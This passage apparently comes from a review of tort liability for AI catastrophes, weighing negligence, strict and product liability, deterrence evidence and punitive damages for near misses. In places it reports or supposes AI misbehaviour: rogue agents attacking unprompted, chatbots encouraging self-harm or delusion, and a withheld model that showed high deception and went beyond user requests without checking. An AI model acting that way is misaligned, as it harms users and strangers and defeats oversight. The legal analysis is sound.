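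Even if the plaintiffs prove all this, negligence law would make the developer pay for only part of the harm. The families of people who died in the blackout could recover damages, and so could someone whose equipment burned out, but a shop whose only loss was a week's sales usually could not. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

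### What product liability would change

Product liability would make some of these cases easier to prove. Under one California test, a plaintiff only has to show that a product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer is then liable unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In the rogue agent case, that burden would fall on the company that knows the most about the agent.

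The rules apply only to a product that someone has sold or distributed commercially, so they would miss many of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan goes through the main possibilities, assuming that courts accept AI models as products at all:

| Where the harm starts | Does product liability apply? |
|---|---|
| A customer pays to use the model | Yes |
| The developer publishes the weights for commercial advantage | Arguably |
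| The developer publishes the weights with no commercial motive | Almost certainly not |
| The developer gives a private copy to an outside tester, and someone there steals it | No |
| The developer uses the model only inside the company | No |
| A thief takes the model from storage | No |

Internal use of models is an especially important gap because many people in the industry expect some of the worst risks to come from it. Negligence covers all six situations, although a court could still make an exception for some.

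Even when a developer has sold its model, the harm may result from the developer's conduct rather than a defect in the model. A company might give a dangerous but very useful model to a customer who plainly can't be trusted with it, or its staff might fail to notice that a user is planning an attack. Ramakrishnan thinks asking jurors about "an alternative design" would distract them from the real question of whether the developer behaved carefully.

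### The dispute over strict liability

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil suggests that courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable frontier AI systems as abnormally dangerous, a legal category that includes blasting. He accepts that this would extend the law significantly but thinks it fits the category's purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar argument and adds a comparison with nuclear waste.

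Strict liability would help most in the rogue agent case. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence "has no purchase" on behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Under strict liability, the victims wouldn't need to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan answers that a jury could find the release itself unreasonable, and that a developer would be foolish to tell jurors it had released a system it couldn't control. In the lawsuits he found over models' dangerous behaviour, no AI developer had tried this defence, and all of them said they had taken reasonable precautions. He is probably right about a model that encourages a teenager to kill himself, but jurors might be more forgiving of a developer whose agent had worked safely for millions of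 customers before it did something no expert had foreseen.

Strict liability would do less for victims of AI used as a weapon. Courts generally apply it to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, so a gun shop is not strictly liable for a shooting. The latest version of the Restatement also excludes any activity in common usage, and frontier AI may soon fall under that exclusion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match his company's most powerful hacking model within a year and a half.

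A legislature could override these limits, but Ramakrishnan thinks it shouldn't. It would have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous, and he sees no clear line between planning an attack on a power grid, finding flaws in complicated software and finding flaws in simple software. He also worries about liability for useful answers that a few people will misuse. If a developer had to pay whenever someone harmed themselves using its model's advice about safe doses of a medicine, it would train the model to refuse such questions far too often.

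Weil proposes to address that kind of worry by subsidising the benefits of AI separately. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's incentive to have its model refuse a particular question. The developer would receive the subsidy whether or not the model discussed medicines, and would still save money if the model refused. Only a subsidy for each useful answer would fix this, and no government is likely to create one. This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to everything a model does, but a weaker reason to reject a rule that covers only an agent's unprompted attacks, which have no benefits to protect.

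He also thinks strict liability works badly when the damages would bankrupt the developer anyway, because extra care wouldn't reduce what it has to pay. Under negligence, extra care might save the developer, because a jury could then find that it wasn't at fault.

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes also prefer negligence to strict liability. They doubt that legislators would accept a comparison between AI and blasting, because the dangers of blasting are familiar and undisputed, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. They would rather set demanding duties for developers and make a developer prove that it met them. They note that courts have managed to judge technical matters before, including the safety of a chainsaw. One could reply that if nobody knows how to make a system safe, it's unfair to leave strangers with the losses just because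 the developer tried its best.

Reversing the burden of proof would remove much of the difficulty in the rogue agent case, but it would not have all the effects of strict liability. A developer that proved it had taken every worthwhile precaution would owe nothing for any remaining harm, so it might still have too little reason to keep the system off the market.

Other scholars would not choose a single rule. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes using negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the application and the type of harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) opposes new rules for particular technologies and favors letting judges adapt general principles case by case.

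### AI lawsuits so far

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that a companion chatbot had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and accepted that the chatbot was a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not ideas or expression within it. That limit could matter in the weapon case, because a developer might argue that instructions for making a pathogen are just information.

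Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case before it reached a jury, along with four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. A settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't bind other courts.

Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft app is one, and a federal judge in California took the same view of some features of social media platforms. A California state judge decided that social media platforms are not products, but let negligence claims against them proceed. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled the question for software in general.

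*Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025, shows how plaintiffs try to prove carelessness. They allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI pointed to its testing and disputed causation, saying that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company on a single day in November 2025.

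A suit filed in December 2025 is closer to the catastrophic cases because the victim was not the chatbot's user. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. The court will have to consider whether OpenAI is responsible for a crime a user committed against someone else.

According to Ramakrishnan, courts had only started to rule on the first major group of these cases by mid-2026. The cases show that families can get past a motion to dismiss and that companies will sometimes pay. They are weaker evidence about liability for mass harm, because most concern harm to one person or family and the plaintiffs could identify the AI system involved from the start.

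### How jurors divide the blame

Juries often have to divide responsibility among several parties, and some jurors will want to blame the AI system itself. The system can't be a defendant or pay damages, so its share has to go to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that share goes in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*.

The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person judged two of four accidental harms: a fake kidnapping scam, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide it again among the other three.

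About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. They did so in 97 responses, and in 71 of these (73%), some of the system's share went to the victim or the user once the system was excluded. One participant, for example, first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. With the system excluded, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

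The 73% figure probably overstates the problem because it includes people who scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, a natural way to make them add up to 100%. Allowing for that, blame shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 responses (27%).

The researchers also tested whether people adjust their findings of fault to get the financial result they want. Some states give victims nothing if they are even slightly at fault, and some make a defendant liable for the full damages once its share of fault passes a threshold. Participants learned either one of these rules or rules without sudden jumps in payment, then divided the fault a final time while a calculator showed who would pay what. Only 10 of 258 responses (3.9%) crossed the threshold after participants learned a rule with a jump, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that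 legislatures could make careless AI companies jointly and severally liable without tempting many jurors to invent fault.

The cases were small accidents with no deliberate crime, and participants answered alone instead of arguing with 11 other jurors. Still, the results suggest why the rule for dividing damages could matter so much after a catastrophe. Jurors in the weapon case would presumably put most of the blame on the killer. If they gave him 90% and the state used several liability, the developer would owe only a tenth of the damages. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay a tenth of the harm took neither precaution. Under joint and several liability, the developer in the weapon case would be liable for the whole amount.

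### European liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have kept fault-based liability but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for the harms it covers. It applies to products released from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable.

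The directive can cover catastrophic harm, since it applies to death, injury and property damage and sets no limit on the total. It would help most in the rogue agent case. It could also apply in the weapon case if the model lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability. But only individuals can claim, so the electricity company would have to rely on other laws. A developer can also usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which may be true of some of the most worrying AI failures. The directive would probably not cover the theft, because the developer had never put its model on the market.

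## Whether the threat of being sued makes firms safer

Premise 3 is that firms that expect to pay for harm take more care. Shavell's model predicts this, and researchers have tested whether real firms behave this way in several industries. They usually look for a change in how much some people could lose in court and check whether accidents changed too. Studies of medicine have produced conflicting results. Studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines have mostly not found that more liability led manufacturers to make safer products.

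### Medical malpractice

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from American hospitals. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages injured patients could win for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compares hospitals in these states with hospitals in 26 states that introduced no cap. It uses records of patients discharged between 1999 and 2010 to track 22 kinds of mostly preventable harm, such as surgeons leaving an object inside a patient.

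Needleman (2022) reports in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* that preventable harm rose by about 16% after states capped malpractice damages, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. Needleman, a professor of health policy, thinks the study behind these figures had the best chance of finding a deterrent effect if there was one, because it followed the same states before and after the change and pooled many types of injury that are too rare to study one at a time.

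The size of the effect is surprising because malpractice law threatens doctors only weakly. In 2015, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early draft of the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. She pointed out that only around 2% of negligently injured patients sue. One in six valid claims wins nothing. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums don't usually depend on their own records. If such a weak threat made hospitals safer, a stronger one might do much more. But only five states introduced caps, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in health care or regulation there could have caused the rise in injuries. They also relied on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries.

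Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, used a national survey of hospital records and found no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages. They found some evidence that care improved when states raised the legal standard of care. In malpractice cases, courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor who already follows common practice gains little legal protection from doing better, however large the damages are. If this explains the result, the standard that courts apply may matter more than the amount they award.

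Most other studies of malpractice find no effect. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care with a measure of liability, such as state laws or insurance premiums.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth and related care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
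| Deaths in other kinds of care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

These counts probably understate how effective liability is. Needleman objects that a small study can easily miss a real effect. He reads all but one of the studies of legal reforms as producing estimates consistent with worse care when liability fell, though some of these estimates were not statistically significant.

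*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) explains that causation can also run in the other direction, because careless doctors attract more claims. If lawsuits also make doctors more careful, the two effects could cancel out in the 21 of the 37 studies that measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the cost of insurance. Sage and Underhill also note that doctors often understand their own state's law poorly, so a change in it may not affect what they do.

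### Small aircraft

American makers of small private planes spent $24 million fighting and paying liability claims in 1976, and $210 million in 1986. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports that the rate of fatal accidents had been falling for many years, but fell more slowly as liability grew. This comparison has no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without the lawsuits.

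There is some evidence that lawsuits against plane makers made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008) argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that the cost of liability cut sales of new planes by 90%, so people kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots switched to home-built planes, which have more accidents. The recession of the early 1980s may also have reduced sales, in which case liability caused less of the drop.

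In 1994 Congress reduced this liability with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred product liability claims against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane was more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cutoff to compare planes whose manufacturers could no longer face these claims with planes whose manufacturers still could. They sampled 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. Half of the sample had had at least one accident, compared with only 13% of all planes, so they weighted the results to correct for this.

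Ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok's own summary of the published paper. Owners retired older planes, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. This suggests that the right to sue had created moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear the loss.

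The study is evidence about owners and pilots rather than manufacturers, which could do little about the safety of planes they had sold 18 years earlier. It still supports the idea behind premise 3, because people took more care when they had to bear more of the loss. It is also relevant to the argument that AI developers will be careful because a catastrophe would kill them too. Pilots were already risking their own lives, yet they became more careful when they lost the right to sue.

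But it also suggests a possible drawback of making AI developers liable. A business might supervise an AI agent less closely if it expects the developer to pay for the agent's mistakes.

### Whether liability adds to markets and regulation

Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability adds little to the safety of widely sold products because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators already set safety rules for planes, cars and drugs. Lawsuits are also expensive, with the two sides together spending more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

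For cars, they rely on work by John Graham, who looked for a link between product liability and American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no measurable effect. Graham also studied five safety problems in detail. One was the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. Ford changed the design after bad publicity and pressure from the regulator. Graham did not conclude that liability was necessary for any of the five improvements, although it may have brought some of them about sooner.

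They cite a study of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Its manufacturers faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. This may only show that the manufacturers had no safer version to switch to.

Studies of drivers' own liability have also produced mixed results. New Zealand and Quebec replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault compensation, and some researchers found that road deaths then rose markedly. Engstrom reports that other researchers found no effect when they used data from US states.

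Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell overstate the evidence. They consider planes and vaccines unusual products. A plane is useless if it can't stay in the air, so its manufacturer would work hard to prevent crashes even if nobody could sue. They also cite interviews published in 1983, in which executives of large companies indicated that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did. However, the executives often couldn't tell what the law required them to change.

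They also point out that the studies of planes, cars and vaccines tested only the move from negligence to stricter product liability, not what would happen if victims couldn't sue at all. This matters for AI because developers are already liable for negligence. The studies give some reason to doubt that stricter liability would make developers much safer, but they can't show what would happen if a certificate protected a careless developer from all liability.

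Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, such as fishermen after an oil spill or people who live near a chemical plant that explodes, because those victims can't punish the company by buying from someone else. Most victims of an engineered disease would be in the same position, so Polinsky and Shavell's scepticism about liability applies less to AI catastrophes than to defective cars. This part of their argument is theoretical, though, because in the industries they review, the people most at risk are usually the product's users.

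### How AI companies have responded to lawsuits

Companies sued over deaths linked to chatbots have changed their products quickly. Character Technologies announced new protections for minors, including a message that directs users to a suicide helpline, at about the time Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024. A year later, the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November 2025.

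OpenAI published plans for parental controls on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, and introduced the controls on 29 September.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the lawsuits. By the time Character Technologies barred minors from open-ended chats, a judge had allowed Garcia's case to proceed. But the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California had passed a law about them, and US senators had proposed banning them for minors. OpenAI was under similar pressure. After it announced parental controls but before it introduced them, the Commission included it in the same inquiry, and Raine's father testified to a Senate committee.

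OpenAI had also made some changes before the Raine family sued. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, days after releasing it, because users complained. In early August it added reminders to take a break from long conversations.

Press coverage and lawsuits may not be separate causes. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that lawsuits can uncover a product's dangers, which attracts journalists and regulators, whose work then leads to more lawsuits. The Raine family's complaint quoted their son's conversations with ChatGPT at length, and reporters used it in their stories. If families had no right to sue, the press and the Senate might have had less to discuss. If so, liability would be more useful than it appears when lawsuits and press coverage are compared as separate causes, though the benefit would come from publicity as much as from the fear of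 paying damages.

These changes also cost the companies relatively little and addressed a specific harm that the public could easily understand. They are weak evidence that a developer would give up a valuable model to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a valuable model without any court ordering it to. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first.

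This shows that a developer can be cautious before anyone has been hurt. Liability may still have played a part, because OpenAI was already defending several lawsuits and may have worried about more. But customers don't want a model that deceives them or ignores their instructions, so releasing it could also have damaged the company's reputation and sales. A harder test of a developer's caution would be a model that customers like but that could help someone make a weapon.

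### Why catastrophes are different

The studies of doctors and pilots all depend on accidents being common enough to count. Helland and Tabarrok's sample covered 367,176 years of aircraft ownership, but accidents were so rare that they still had to include extra planes that had been in accidents. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and none has yet caused a disaster that killed thousands of people.

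Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a new liability law would halve this. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe would be 37% without the law and 61% with it. Ten quiet years would therefore be very weak evidence that the law worked, even if it had halved the risk.

Even in medicine, the evidence is weaker for the most serious harm. Zabinski and Black found more injuries after the caps but no noticeable rise in deaths. In Mello and colleagues' review, 15 of the 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth care found no association with liability. Deaths may be harder to study because they are rarer and have many other causes. Or doctors may already do all they can to avoid killing patients, and liability may mainly affect smaller mistakes.

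Firms also learn from frequent accidents. A hospital that pays for several infections a year can see which wards they come from and whether a new cleaning routine helps. An AI developer gets no such feedback about a catastrophe that has never happened, so it would have to respond to a danger its own experts may disagree about. Near misses could provide some, but only if someone recognises them as warnings.

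### Hiding risks and leaving the market

A firm that fears lawsuits can take more care, but it can also try to make itself harder to sue. Engstrom notes that many experts believe malpractice law discourages doctors from admitting mistakes, which makes future mistakes harder to prevent. Sage and Underhill likewise say that many doctors see a malpractice claim almost as a criminal accusation and become less open as a result.

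Some doctors also respond to the threat of being sued by providing unnecessary services, a practice known as defensive medicine. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes this practice as one possible reason for rising health care costs. An AI developer could similarly spend its safety budget on warnings and paperwork that would impress a jury but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

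The more worrying possibility is that developers stop looking for dangers. A test that shows a model can help someone make a pathogen also gives future plaintiffs a document proving that the developer knew. Suppose that a model has a hidden flaw that will cause $1 billion of expected harm, and that fixing it would cost $500 million. A cheap test would reveal the flaw. Under negligence, the developer's choices might look like this:

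| What the developer does | Chance a jury finds it careless | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 30% | $300 million in expected damages |
| Tests and releases the model anyway | 90% | $900 million in expected damages |
| Tests and fixes the flaw | 0% | $500 million for the fix |

Not testing is the developer's cheapest choice, even though fixing the flaw would prevent twice as much harm as it costs. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion for an unfixed flaw whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it would do better to test and fix it. A negligence rule could produce the same result if juries treated the failure to test as careless. In this example, the developer would test if its chance of being found liable for not testing were above 50%.

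Punitive damages could further discourage AI developers from researching risks, because an internal report that warned of a flaw would be good evidence of recklessness. It is hard to know whether any developer has avoided research for this reason, since there would be no test results to find.

Some firms would leave the market. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes under pressure from lawsuits, and Piper went bankrupt. All three resumed production after the 1994 law. If a reckless AI developer shut down, the risk would fall. But if the most careful developers left first because they had the most money to lose, their customers might switch to models from companies that courts can't reach, much as pilots kept flying old planes.

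Liability might also favour familiar risks over new ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that a new product can be safer overall while creating risks that the old one didn't have. If courts treat the new risks more harshly, a company has a reason to keep selling the old product. An AI developer might then hesitate to replace a model whose faults are well known with one that is probably safer but less predictable.

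### What would count as direct evidence

Researchers can't wait for enough AI catastrophes to compare, so they would have to study precautions instead. The most useful finding would be that developers facing greater liability took expensive precautions against mass harm without customers or regulators demanding them. For example, they might protect a model's weights from well-funded thieves, or delay a profitable release because the model could help someone make a pathogen. If developers instead hired more lawyers, wrote fewer internal reports and stopped testing for dangerous abilities, this would be evidence against premise 3.

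A comparison group is hard to find because the largest developers sell similar products in the same countries and face much the same laws. The European Union's new product liability rules offer one possible comparison, because they cover models companies put on the market but not models they use only internally. If a developer became more careful with the models it sells in Europe than with equally dangerous models it uses only internally, liability would be a plausible explanation, though customers' demands or other European rules could also explain the difference.

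Internal records could help separate these causes. Emails or board minutes might show that executives delayed a model because they feared having to pay for a disaster, and that they did so before journalists or regulators were involved. A few such cases would not establish how often liability changes a decision, but they would be more relevant to catastrophic risk than another study of hospital injuries.

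## Harm too large for any developer to pay

Premise 4 is that liability keeps developers careful even when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Ordinary damages don't fully do this, because a company can't lose more than it owns. One proposal would make developers pay extra after near misses, and another would make a developer's rivals pay the damages it can't. Either could help with disasters that cost tens of billions of dollars, but both work much less well for disasters that would kill millions of people.

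### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose someone with $30,000 causes an accident that does $100,000 of harm. A court can order them to pay the full amount, but they will lose only the $30,000. They therefore have no more reason to be careful than if the harm had been $30,000, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

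In the running example, a developer that could pay for a $50 billion catastrophe would take both precautions, A and B. If it is strictly liable but has only $20 billion, its choices look like this:

| Precautions taken | Yearly cost of care | Remaining yearly risk | Damages the developer expects to pay | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $200 million | $200 million | $500 million |
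| A only | $150 million | 0.5% | $100 million | $250 million | $400 million |
| B only | $60 million | 0.6% | $120 million | $180 million | $360 million |
| A and B | $210 million | 0.1% | $20 million | $230 million | $260 million |

The developer's cheapest choice is to take only precaution B, which leaves a 0.6% risk, six times the risk with both precautions. Adding A would cost $150 million and prevent $250 million of expected harm a year, but it would reduce the damages the developer expects to pay by only $100 million. A developer with more than $30 billion would take both precautions, and one with less than $15 billion would take neither.

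Limited assets also affect whether the developer releases the system. A developer that could pay for all the harm would not release the system in the running example, because its yearly earnings of $230 million wouldn't cover the total cost. A developer with only $20 billion to lose takes precaution B and releases the system because it expects to make $50 million a year, which leaves society $130 million a year worse off.

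Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. Suppose courts require both precautions and the developer has $28 billion. Taking both costs it $210 million, whereas taking only B costs $228 million including expected damages, so it takes both. Under strict liability it would take only B, because it could still owe damages after taking both. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence works better when a judgment could bankrupt the developer. But a developer with $20 billion would take only B under either rule.

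Companies that can't pay may also choose the wrong kind of precaution. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006), they may prefer measures that make an accident less likely over measures that make it less harmful. Suppose that better monitoring would let the developer stop a runaway agent sooner and halve the damage from $50 billion to $25 billion. The developer would lose its $20 billion in either case, so the monitoring would save it nothing.

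Shavell considers several remedies. A legislature could require companies to own enough to pay for any harm they might cause, but this would exclude some that could easily pay for the harm expected of them. A developer that took both precautions would cause $50 million of expected harm a year, yet it would need $50 billion to be allowed to operate. The threat of prison could deter executives whose company has little to lose. Regulators could require particular precautions if they knew which ones, and compulsory insurance could help if insurers could tell how careful a company was. Courts could also collect from a company's owners, which would help if the owners had money and could control what the company did.

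### Evidence from polluting companies

In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to collect from the owners of polluting companies. Superfund, a federal law, makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites. Some appeals courts had made parent companies pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if they controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had operated the site themselves.

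Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment, comparing plants in regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in regions where courts had already applied a narrow rule. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents gained protection put about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to production, such as modifying equipment, by 15% to 17%. Output and employment did not noticeably change, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care.

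The extra pollution came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries. This fits Shavell's theory, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. The study also supports premise 3, because these companies took less care when their owners had less to lose. But the pollution was routine and the effect was fairly small, so it is hard to say how much limited assets would affect precautions against a disaster that has never happened.

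Companies can also structure themselves so that less of their money is at risk. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that an extra layer of corporate structure was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Dirtier businesses may choose more layers, so this doesn't show that the structure caused the pollution. Still, an AI developer could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, and victims might then be unable to reach the parent company's money.

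### How much developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered which AI developers could pay a $20 billion judgment. He chose that figure because it is about the most that private insurers would cover for one company. In the table, annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Developer | Finances in Trout's comparison | Could it pay $20 billion? |
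|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Net assets and revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion and backed by Elon Musk, who was worth about $374 billion | More likely than other start-ups |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; projected 2025 revenue of $13 billion | Perhaps, if investors put in more money |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion; annualised revenue of about $2 billion | Perhaps, if investors put in more money |
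| Mistral | Valued at about $6 billion; annualised revenue of about $30 million | Probably not |

Trout's figures date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the start-ups' finances were changing fast. OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, but the company lost an estimated $5 billion that year, and its projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to what victims could collect. Customers and investors might also leave after a disaster bad enough to produce a $20 billion judgment.

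$20 billion is small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. In 2025 investors valued each of the four largest companies in Trout's comparison in the low trillions, so none of them could pay for a pandemic as costly as COVID-19, even by selling everything it owned.

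Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the main reason developers take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks competition and overconfidence matter at least as much as limited assets. His view is an intuition about sums that the largest companies could pay. A disaster costing trillions would exceed what any developer could pay, and victims would bear most of the harm.

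### Punitive damages for near misses

In its 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic favoured making developers liable only after a catastrophe had happened. Weil objects that this can't deter the worst catastrophes, because their victims could never collect damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in near-miss cases such as his example of a deceptive drug trial.

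He gives a formula for the award in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm for which victims could never collect damages.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected to the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

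Suppose that the AI system in the running example has a 5% chance each year of a near miss that does $100 million of harm. For simplicity, treat the victims as one plaintiff and the near miss as the only compensable harm in the formula. If the developer has $20 billion, a $50 billion catastrophe would leave $30 billion unpaid. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, N is $300 million. CP is $100 million, and CT is 5% of that, or $5 million. There is only one kind of near miss, so EP and EA are equal and cancel out. The award is

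$300 million × ($100 million ÷ $5 million) = $6 billion

The developer would pay $6 billion about once every 20 years, or $300 million a year on average. That average equals the expected annual harm it would otherwise leave unpaid.

The effect on its behaviour depends on whether the same precautions prevent near misses and catastrophes. If each precaution reduces both in the same proportion, the developer's costs become:

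| Precautions taken | Yearly chance of a near miss | Expected punitive damages | Total cost before punitive damages | New total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $300 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| A only | 2.5% | $150 million | $250 million | $400 million |
| B only | 3% | $180 million | $180 million | $360 million |
| A and B | 0.5% | $30 million | $230 million | $260 million |

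These totals now match society's costs, so the developer takes both precautions. They exclude ordinary compensation for near misses, which adds at most $5 million a year.

The last part of the formula matters when there are several kinds of near miss. EP is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's kind of injury by 1%. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose that half of the compensable harm comes from agents that deceive people, with an elasticity of 1, and half from ordinary mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so a $100 million deception case would bring an award of $10 billion and an equally harmful mistake would bring $2 billion, giving the developer more reason to prevent deception.

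### Removing the warnings but not the danger

A fixed award of $6 billion would fail if precautions affected near misses and catastrophes differently. Suppose precaution A prevents only catastrophes that come without warning and therefore does not reduce near misses. Taking both precautions would then cost the developer $410 million a year, compared with $360 million for B alone, so the developer would leave out A, as it did without punitive damages.

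Weil's formula deals with this by adjusting the award to the developer's own risk. If the developer adds A to B, N falls from $180 million to $30 million. The chance of a near miss stays at 3%, so the award falls from $6 billion to $1 billion, and taking both precautions is again the cheapest choice. If the developer halves the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, each award doubles and its expected damages stay the same. But the jury must know which precautions the developer took and how much each one helped.

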